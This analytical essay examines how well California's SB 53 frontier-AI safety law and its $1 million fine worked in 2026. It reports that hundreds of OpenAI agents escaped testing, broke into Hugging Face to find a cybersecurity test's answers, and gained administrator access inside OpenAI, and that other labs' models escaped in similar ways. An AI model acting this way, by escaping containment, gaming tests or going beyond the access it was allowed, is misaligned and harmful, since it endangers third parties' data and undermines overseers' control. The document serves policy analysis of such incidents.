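SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the biggest had already done so in some form. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it promises to do if a model has them. Finding a framework on a developer's website in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that the law worked.

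A large developer can now be fined for breaking the promises in its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading the public. Whether developers kept burdensome promises or rewrote them is useful evidence of the fines' effect.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judges the law by a different standard. It argues that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and letting government check their claims. A small fine is better suited to that purpose than to preventing a catastrophe, as long as the government gets the information. The report's contributors and advisers include people who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.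 A year after the law passed, the report still listed how detailed a framework should be as a choice for California to make.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

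OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it.

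The critics disputed both parts of this defence. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI broke no promise if its reading is right, but it wrote the promise, interpreted it, and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. New York's employers have similar freedom, but a California court could overrule OpenAI's reading if the Attorney General sued. His office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has announced no penalty since.

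OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to its framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Perhaps its staff believed the framework already said this, or perhaps nobody there worried much about a $1 million fine. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

Because of the law, the critics could say that OpenAI might have broken a state law, rather than accuse it only of breaking a voluntary policy. Fortune ran the story on that basis. There is no sign that the accusation made OpenAI handle the model differently.

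### The attack that SB 53 missed

The July attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint California later filed. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets.

California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody can fall outside the law's list of reportable incidents.

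Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stronger SB 1047. Its penalties for property damage might have applied to the attack if a court had treated the break-in as damage.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the AI Act, though similar incidents in future may not be. California's law didn't require a report because it defines a reportable incident differently, not because its maximum fine is far lower than Europe's. Raising California's fine to $1 billion would not have obliged OpenAI to report this incident.

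OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but it had little choice, since it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days that their own models had escaped in similar ways. Anthropic and Meta may have feared that reporters would find out, or wanted to look candid while OpenAI was in trouble. SB 53 may also have made disclosure seem normal, but fear of its fine can't explain disclosures that the law didn't require.

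Voluntary disclosure left a lot out. During a state investigation, OpenAI reported more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI still refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about.

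By the Carnegie report's standard, this is a poor result. The most important evidence about AI risk in the law's first year came from the victim of an attack, companies' voluntary statements and the state's investigation.

OpenAI changed its safety practices after the attack. In a 26 August report, it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Constantin reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules because the agents had broken out. A company has strong reasons to make such changes after its software has attacked another business, whatever the fine for breaking a reporting law.

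### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had opposed in 2025. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. None of these requests concerned the size of the fine.

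OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack on the developer's own systems. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI's separate request on cybersecurity addresses preventing models from getting around internal controls, but not reporting it when they do.

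Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the request to the July attack, and the timing leaves little doubt that they are connected. OpenAI's motive is less clear. Under McAdams's theory of coordination, it may have wanted a law that would make its rivals monitor their tests as closely as it now had to. It could also have been trying to repair its reputation with a request that carried little risk, since legislators might never act on it.

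Either way, a company that cared only about the expected penalty would have no reason to ask for more duties, but it would if the law mattered in other ways, such as by binding competitors or reassuring customers. This is modest evidence that the content of a law with a low cap on fines matters to the companies it covers.

### The lawsuit under older laws

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and a linked company, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November 2026. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people.

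The case rests on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants the court to stop the alleged practices and to make the defendants return improperly obtained money, surrender profits, and each pay up to $2,500 for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

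That $2,500 fine is 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. If a court counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the limit would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. As under SB 53, the number of violations matters far more than the fine for each one.

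The state doesn't appear to be asking for an SB 53 penalty, since the complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53 and Xinhua lists only the $2,500 fines. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, by arguing that breaching it was one of the "unlawful" practices that the Unfair Competition Law covers.

Some of the alleged conduct, such as misleading statements about safeguards, resembles what SB 53 forbids. But the state would have to prove that the conduct was connected to catastrophic risk or to a breach of the published framework. That would be a lot of work for a $1 million fine when general laws offer stronger remedies.

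The state would also have had published promises to compare with OpenAI's conduct if SB 53 had never passed. OpenAI had voluntarily published its framework since 2023 and had often described its safeguards in public, so the state could probably have brought much the same case.

### How the explanations fare

Neither New York City nor California has raised its fine or repealed its law, so these two cases are only a loose test of the predictions in the earlier table.

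| Explanation | New York City's hiring law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fits well: the city rarely checked and few employers posted audits | Unclear: the large developers had frameworks before the fine existed |
| Coordination | Employers saw few others posting audits, and only about half of the 2023 reports had a successor | OpenAI's request fits a company that wants rivals to share its duties |
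| News about approval | Little effect likely, because nobody can tell who is in breach | Bad publicity over GPT-5.3-Codex, with no visible change in conduct |
| News about danger | Little effect likely, because applicants rarely find the audits | The attack was a much stronger warning than the law |
| Changed values or respect for law | One employer avoided automated tools in New York in order to comply | No clear test yet of a promise that was costly to keep |
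| Company's signal | Weak, because audits are hard to find and often unreliable | Possible in Anthropic's and Meta's voluntary disclosures |

Deterrence explains the results best in New York, but only if the certainty of a penalty matters more than its size. The law's vagueness could also explain them. Schwitters expected precise rules to have a stronger effect than vague ones, and Local Law 144's definition is vague enough that most of the 23 employers who said it didn't apply to them may have sincerely believed it. Employers might post nothing on their websites either because the rule is unclear or because it isn't enforced. The city could separate the two explanations by clarifying the definition first and leaving enforcement alone, but it has no plans to do so.

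California's record is harder to interpret because developers had already done the easiest part of what the law requires. The deterrence model predicted that they would publish documents, stay quiet about incidents that outsiders couldn't discover, and make vague promises. OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents, and its framework is ambiguous, which seem to fit the last two predictions. But SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of those incidents, and OpenAI wrote the framework before the law applied. It may have done both without deciding to break or dodge the law.

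### What one year can't show

SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, and no AI model has clearly caused one on the scale the law defines. We would therefore expect a year without such a disaster with or without the law. If the law cut the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would be very valuable, but decades could pass before a count of disasters showed the difference.

Some of the law's effects also cannot be seen from outside yet. If a confidential incident report led to a fix that was never announced, the law would appear to have done nothing. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, which should at least show whether developers are reporting them.

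Developers have had no chance to learn from a penalty either. Nobody outside the Attorney General's office knows how likely a fine is. In the cookie cases, websites changed most after regulators had acted against named companies. Regulators haven't yet done that under SB 53, and a first fine, even a small one, could change how developers read the law.

Any improvement in late 2026 will be hard to credit to SB 53 because other pressures on developers arose around the same time. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a reported federal investigation of OpenAI and other developers, and a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump that companies were starting to adopt. European fines for general-purpose models became possible in August, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

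The law allows one possible comparison, because smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but don't face the fine. If they comply as well as the large developers do, the fine probably isn't what drives compliance. But there are very few such companies, and they differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in many ways besides the threat of a $1 million fine.

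## What could a small fine achieve for a frontier AI developer?

A $1 million fine could hurt a frontier developer mainly because it would be an official finding that the company broke a safety law. Staff, investors, judges and legislators could all react to it, and their reactions could cost the company far more than the fine. But someone first has to discover the breach and the state then has to prove it in public, and SB 53 makes neither step easy.

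### A few companies that everyone watches

SB 53's fine probably applies to only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first to lose a case would be widely reported, and its rivals' lawyers would read the judgment. OSHA's press releases improved safety at nearby workplaces in the same industry, so a finding against one AI developer might well affect the others. The Attorney General can also monitor a few developers far more easily than New York City could monitor thousands of employers. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the Attorney General's office is still monitoring compliance with SB 53.

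Having a few close rivals can also make coordination fragile. In the earlier example of two rival developers, each would test its model fully only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose a developer has four such rivals, and any one of them could ruin it by rushing. If each rival is independently 90 percent likely to test, the chance that all four will is about 65.6 percent, just below the threshold, so the developer rushes. An expected penalty of $500,000 would lower the threshold to 65 percent, and the developer would test.

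A small fine can therefore matter in a race when a developer's decision whether to test is already close. If each of its four rivals were only 85 percent likely to test, the chance that all four would test would be 52 percent, and the expected penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make the developer test.

Staff may react more strongly than customers. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace, and some have strong views about safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a commentary on California's newest AI bills, that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports two bills that would regulate the company much more tightly. People with such views might protest or leave if a court found that their managers had broken the company's own safety framework. Johnson found that workplaces improved only where strong unions could use bad publicity. AI researchers seldom have a union, but they may have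 similar leverage because they can easily find another job.

Employees can also report breaches, although the law protects them only weakly. Those it covers can sue over retaliation but can win only a court order and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An engineer who lost a job and valuable shares by speaking up might get the job back, but wouldn't get damages under this law.

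Customers have less reason to react. A company choosing between two AI models mostly compares their abilities and prices, and a missing report on bioweapon tests doesn't make a model less capable. Customers stayed with TJ Maxx even after it lost their own data. Investors and insurers have more at stake, because a finding against a developer would make expensive lawsuits and stricter laws more likely.

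### The race and the private rulebooks

Competition works against all of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said at a press conference in December 2026 that developers largely skip basic safety practices. White quotes him as saying that nobody has the time and that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind". Adler was campaigning for one of the new bills, so he had a strong reason to describe the race as severe. But if his description is right, each developer gains by rushing regardless of what its rivals do, and neither an announcement nor a $1 million fine can change that.

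SB 53 also gives developers little to coordinate on, because every company writes its own rules. To know which developers are breaking their promises, an observer has to learn each company's own thresholds and exceptions.

Fining developers for breaking their own promises could stigmatize the wrong company. Vague promises are hard to break, but a developer that promises specific tests by specific dates will eventually miss a deadline. The first company fined might therefore be among the more careful, and its rivals could conclude that they should promise less.

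Many breaches would also stay hidden from the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of the risk from internal models and employees' reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill text in *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. The law firm ZwillGen says the state's yearly incident reports will be anonymised too. This confidentiality is reasonable, because companies will probably tell the government more if their reports aren't made public. But a breach can only damage a company's reputation if people know which company was responsible, so the state can't keep these reports confidential and also use them to threaten companies with bad publicity.

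*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The low cap, which was cut after industry objections, also sent a poor signal. ARI quotes Governor Newsom saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". But *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, called $1 million a high ceiling that was likely to encourage compliance and documentation. That may be true of the duties that cost the least to meet.

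### What could follow from a $1 million fine

SB 53 does not require customers, investors or insurers to respond to a breach. Any loss larger than the fine would have to come through other laws, private contracts or politics.

| Consequence | Where the power comes from | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Further liability for false statements | SB 53, consumer law and securities law | Proving that the statement was misleading and, for investors, that managers knew |
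| Use of a court's finding in other lawsuits | General rules of civil procedure | The company can settle first |
| Loss of contracts or dearer insurance | Private agreements | Customers may depend on the model |
| A tougher law | SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with legislators | Rivals bear most of the cost |

SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can also sue over them under the Unfair Competition Law. Customers who lost money can sue under that law too, but only for refunds and court orders. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's fine, and a court might decide that this also prevents customers from basing a claim on a breach of SB 53.

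Investors could do more damage by suing. Federal securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts, so investors could sue a developer that had told them it was following its framework if a court found that it wasn't. They would still have to prove that managers knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement cost them money. If they succeeded, SB 53's cap on fines wouldn't limit what they could recover.

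People who sue a developer can sometimes rely on a court's earlier finding about the same conduct, without proving it again. The cap may weaken this effect. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the US Supreme Court warned that relying on an earlier finding can be unfair if the defendant had little at stake in the first case and so little reason to fight it. A developer could make that argument after losing a $1 million case, though it would be less persuasive if the company could have foreseen other lawsuits.

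The developer would more likely settle, because paying $1 million without admitting anything is cheap. A settlement like that would leave no finding of a breach for anyone to use. The Attorney General could refuse to settle unless the developer admitted the breach. For a fine this small, the admission would be worth more to the public than the money.

A breach of SB 53 could matter most after a disaster. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to the kind of people it was meant to protect. Victims could try to use this rule whether or not the state had fined the company. Their damages could run to billions of dollars, which is a far more serious threat than the fine, but it will worry only a company that believes a disaster is possible.

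Suppliers commonly promise in their contracts to obey the law. A customer with such a clause could cite a breach of SB 53 to end the contract or ask for a discount, and an insurer could charge the developer more. SB 53 neither creates nor prevents these rights. A hospital or bank that has built its software around one developer's model might complain but remain a customer.

A small fine could lead to a tougher law, the one consequence that SB 53 directly prepares for. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the legislature and the governor, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

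The threat of a new law is a flawed deterrent because the law would burden the whole industry. If one developer's breach adds a 10 percent chance of a law that would cost each of five developers $200 million, the expected cost is $100 million for the industry but only $20 million for the company that broke the rule. That is less than the $50 million the company might gain from an early release.

California's politics on AI safety have shifted since SB 53 passed. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But the order followed the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by AI models, and no court had found a breach of SB 53.

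### The enforcement pyramid

The best theoretical defence of mild penalties is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they persuade and advise. If a company doesn't respond, they move up to warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally suspending or revoking its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

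Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing every breach from the start is expensive and antagonises companies that would have fixed the problem willingly, while relying only on persuasion lets unwilling companies take advantage. A regulator that can escalate to a severe sanction can be friendly at first, and will seldom have to use that sanction.

A small fine can work because of the larger penalty that might follow. Suppose a developer has paid a $1 million fine for releasing its model early and could earn another $50 million by staying in breach. If it expects nothing worse than a second $1 million fine, it carries on. If it sees a 60 percent chance that the state will next order it to withdraw the model, at a cost of $100 million, its expected loss is $60 million. That is more than it would earn, so it stops without the state having to issue the order.

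Britain's cookie campaign escalated from letters to enforcement notices. Without escalation, companies may budget for fines, as some did with Spain's privacy fines.

The table compares the pyramid with California's powers before the bills of December 2026.

| Level of the pyramid | What California can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Discuss its framework with it or publish guidance |
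| Warning | Send letters and subpoenas |
| Civil penalty | Seek up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, or other penalties under general laws |
| Criminal penalty | Nothing under SB 53 |
| Suspending or revoking a licence | Nothing, because developers don't need a licence |

The Attorney General can partly make up for small fines' weak effect on the largest developers by suing under general laws, as he did with OpenAI. A judge could then order a company to change its practices, but such cases can take years, so a developer deciding whether to release a model this month would probably give the threat little weight.

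Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, which is very close to SB 53. Under their proposal, each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak, and the company can then be punished for breaking them. SB 53 leaves out the approval step. For a developer with a weak framework, that omission matters more than the size of the fine, because even a very large fine can't enforce commitments the developer never made.

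Escalating up the enforcement pyramid takes time and works only if the regulator gets another chance, but a first breach could cause a catastrophe. For the most dangerous conduct, a state might need to start near the top.

### Which penalty would work better?

The early release, which gains the developer $50 million, is useful for comparing designs. The table uses a hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion that stays in breach for 100 days.

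| Design | Most the developer could lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cap, as in California | $1 million | Far below the gain |
| Higher cap for repeat breaches, as in New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million next time | The higher cap needs an earlier violation |
| Daily fine of $1 million | $100 million | A company that has hidden a breach has a reason to go on hiding it |
| 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU | $600 million | Turnover may have little to do with the gain |
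| Yearly audit with a flat cap | $1 million, with a higher chance of paying it | Depends on the auditor |
| Order to stop | Most or all of the gain, plus the cost of any delay | Officials may be afraid to use it |

Higher fines for repeat breaches fit the pyramid, but raising the fine from $1 million to $3 million is too small a step to matter, because the larger fine is still only 6 percent of the gain.

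Daily fines work well for missing documents, because everyone can see when the breach began and ended, but they work badly for secret breaches, because they discourage companies from admitting them. If a developer realised after 200 days that it should have reported an incident, and the fine were $1 million a day, it would risk a $200 million penalty by coming forward. Legislators could solve this by sharply reducing the fine for companies that report themselves.

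A fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company. With a 50 percent chance of a penalty, a fine of 0.5 percent of turnover would cancel the gain in this example. But the same breach could cost Google far more than Anthropic, because Google's parent company earns most of its revenue from other businesses. A regulator would need to adjust the fine to the gain, as the CNIL did when it compared Google's fine with Google's profits in France.

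Audits make breaches easier to find. They can't turn the low cap into a deterrent, but they can give staff, investors and journalists something to react to, and a small fine depends most on those reactions for its effect.

The quality of the auditor then matters a great deal. New York City's employers hired their own auditors, and many of the audits were poor. California has passed two laws to prepare for better audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lawmakers are still learning what these evaluators do and where the pitfalls are, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

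An order to stop cuts off the gain from an early release, while a fine only charges the developer for it. Suppose the early release gives the developer a three-week head start worth $50 million, spread evenly over that time. If the state halts the model after one week, the developer keeps about $17 million, then earns nothing from the model while it finishes its tests. If the state acts before the release, the developer gains nothing.

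A popular model might have millions of users. Officials who stopped it over a false alarm would face angry customers and probably a lawsuit, so they might hesitate even when the danger was real. A developer that expects them to hesitate won't be deterred. Combining designs would help, because officials would find it easier to order a stop if an independent evaluator had already documented the problem and the company had ignored a smaller penalty.

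### Transparency first, or stronger powers now?

California began with transparency partly because of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". Supporters of this approach worry that legislators know too little about AI to write good detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

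The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, which makes a low fine tolerable for now.

But the Carnegie report also concludes that California should go beyond SB 53. It recommends that the state build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. Supporters of transparency therefore accept much of the criticism of the current law.

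The case for stronger enforcement is that the evidence has already arrived. Wiener still wishes Newsom had signed SB 1047. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published its own recommendations, drawn up with four outside experts. According to the governor's announcement, it wants:

- the state, and not the companies, to set baseline safety standards;
- independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use;
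- wider incident reporting, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the power to limit recursive self-improvement.

LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) led with the shutdown power. Companies write their own standards, and outsiders can't check whether they follow them. The main recommendations address these weaknesses, which a bigger fine wouldn't fix, and none concerns the size of the fine.

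The legislature took up these ideas within weeks. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode, as co-sponsors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that public accountability can't depend on whether companies choose to share information. It lists the main changes:

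- Developers would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would cover losses of control like those of summer 2026.
- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.
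- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one.

AB 1 has a section on penalties, but Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention fines. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the bill, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". In the pyramid, the evaluators would strengthen the base by spotting problems early, and the emergency orders would fill the gap near the top. If both worked, a fairly small fine in the middle could still persuade a company to change course.

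Other bills go further. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would limit how much of their computing power developers could use for AI research and development, set a minimum for safety spending, and let the state slow the growth of AI capabilities. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes another proposal that would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control.

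Attorney General Bonta is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, which suggests he doesn't think his current powers are enough. His support is weaker evidence that small fines have failed, because officials often ask for more power and he doesn't appear to have sought a fine under SB 53 yet.

The two sides now disagree mainly about how much the state should require before it knows more. AEI's worry about outdated rules applies most to fixed safety standards, which a new generation of models could make irrelevant within months, and less to evaluators and emergency orders, which let officials respond to what a model does. Legislators begin work on the bills in January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has expressed support for new measures, will decide whether to sign what they pass.
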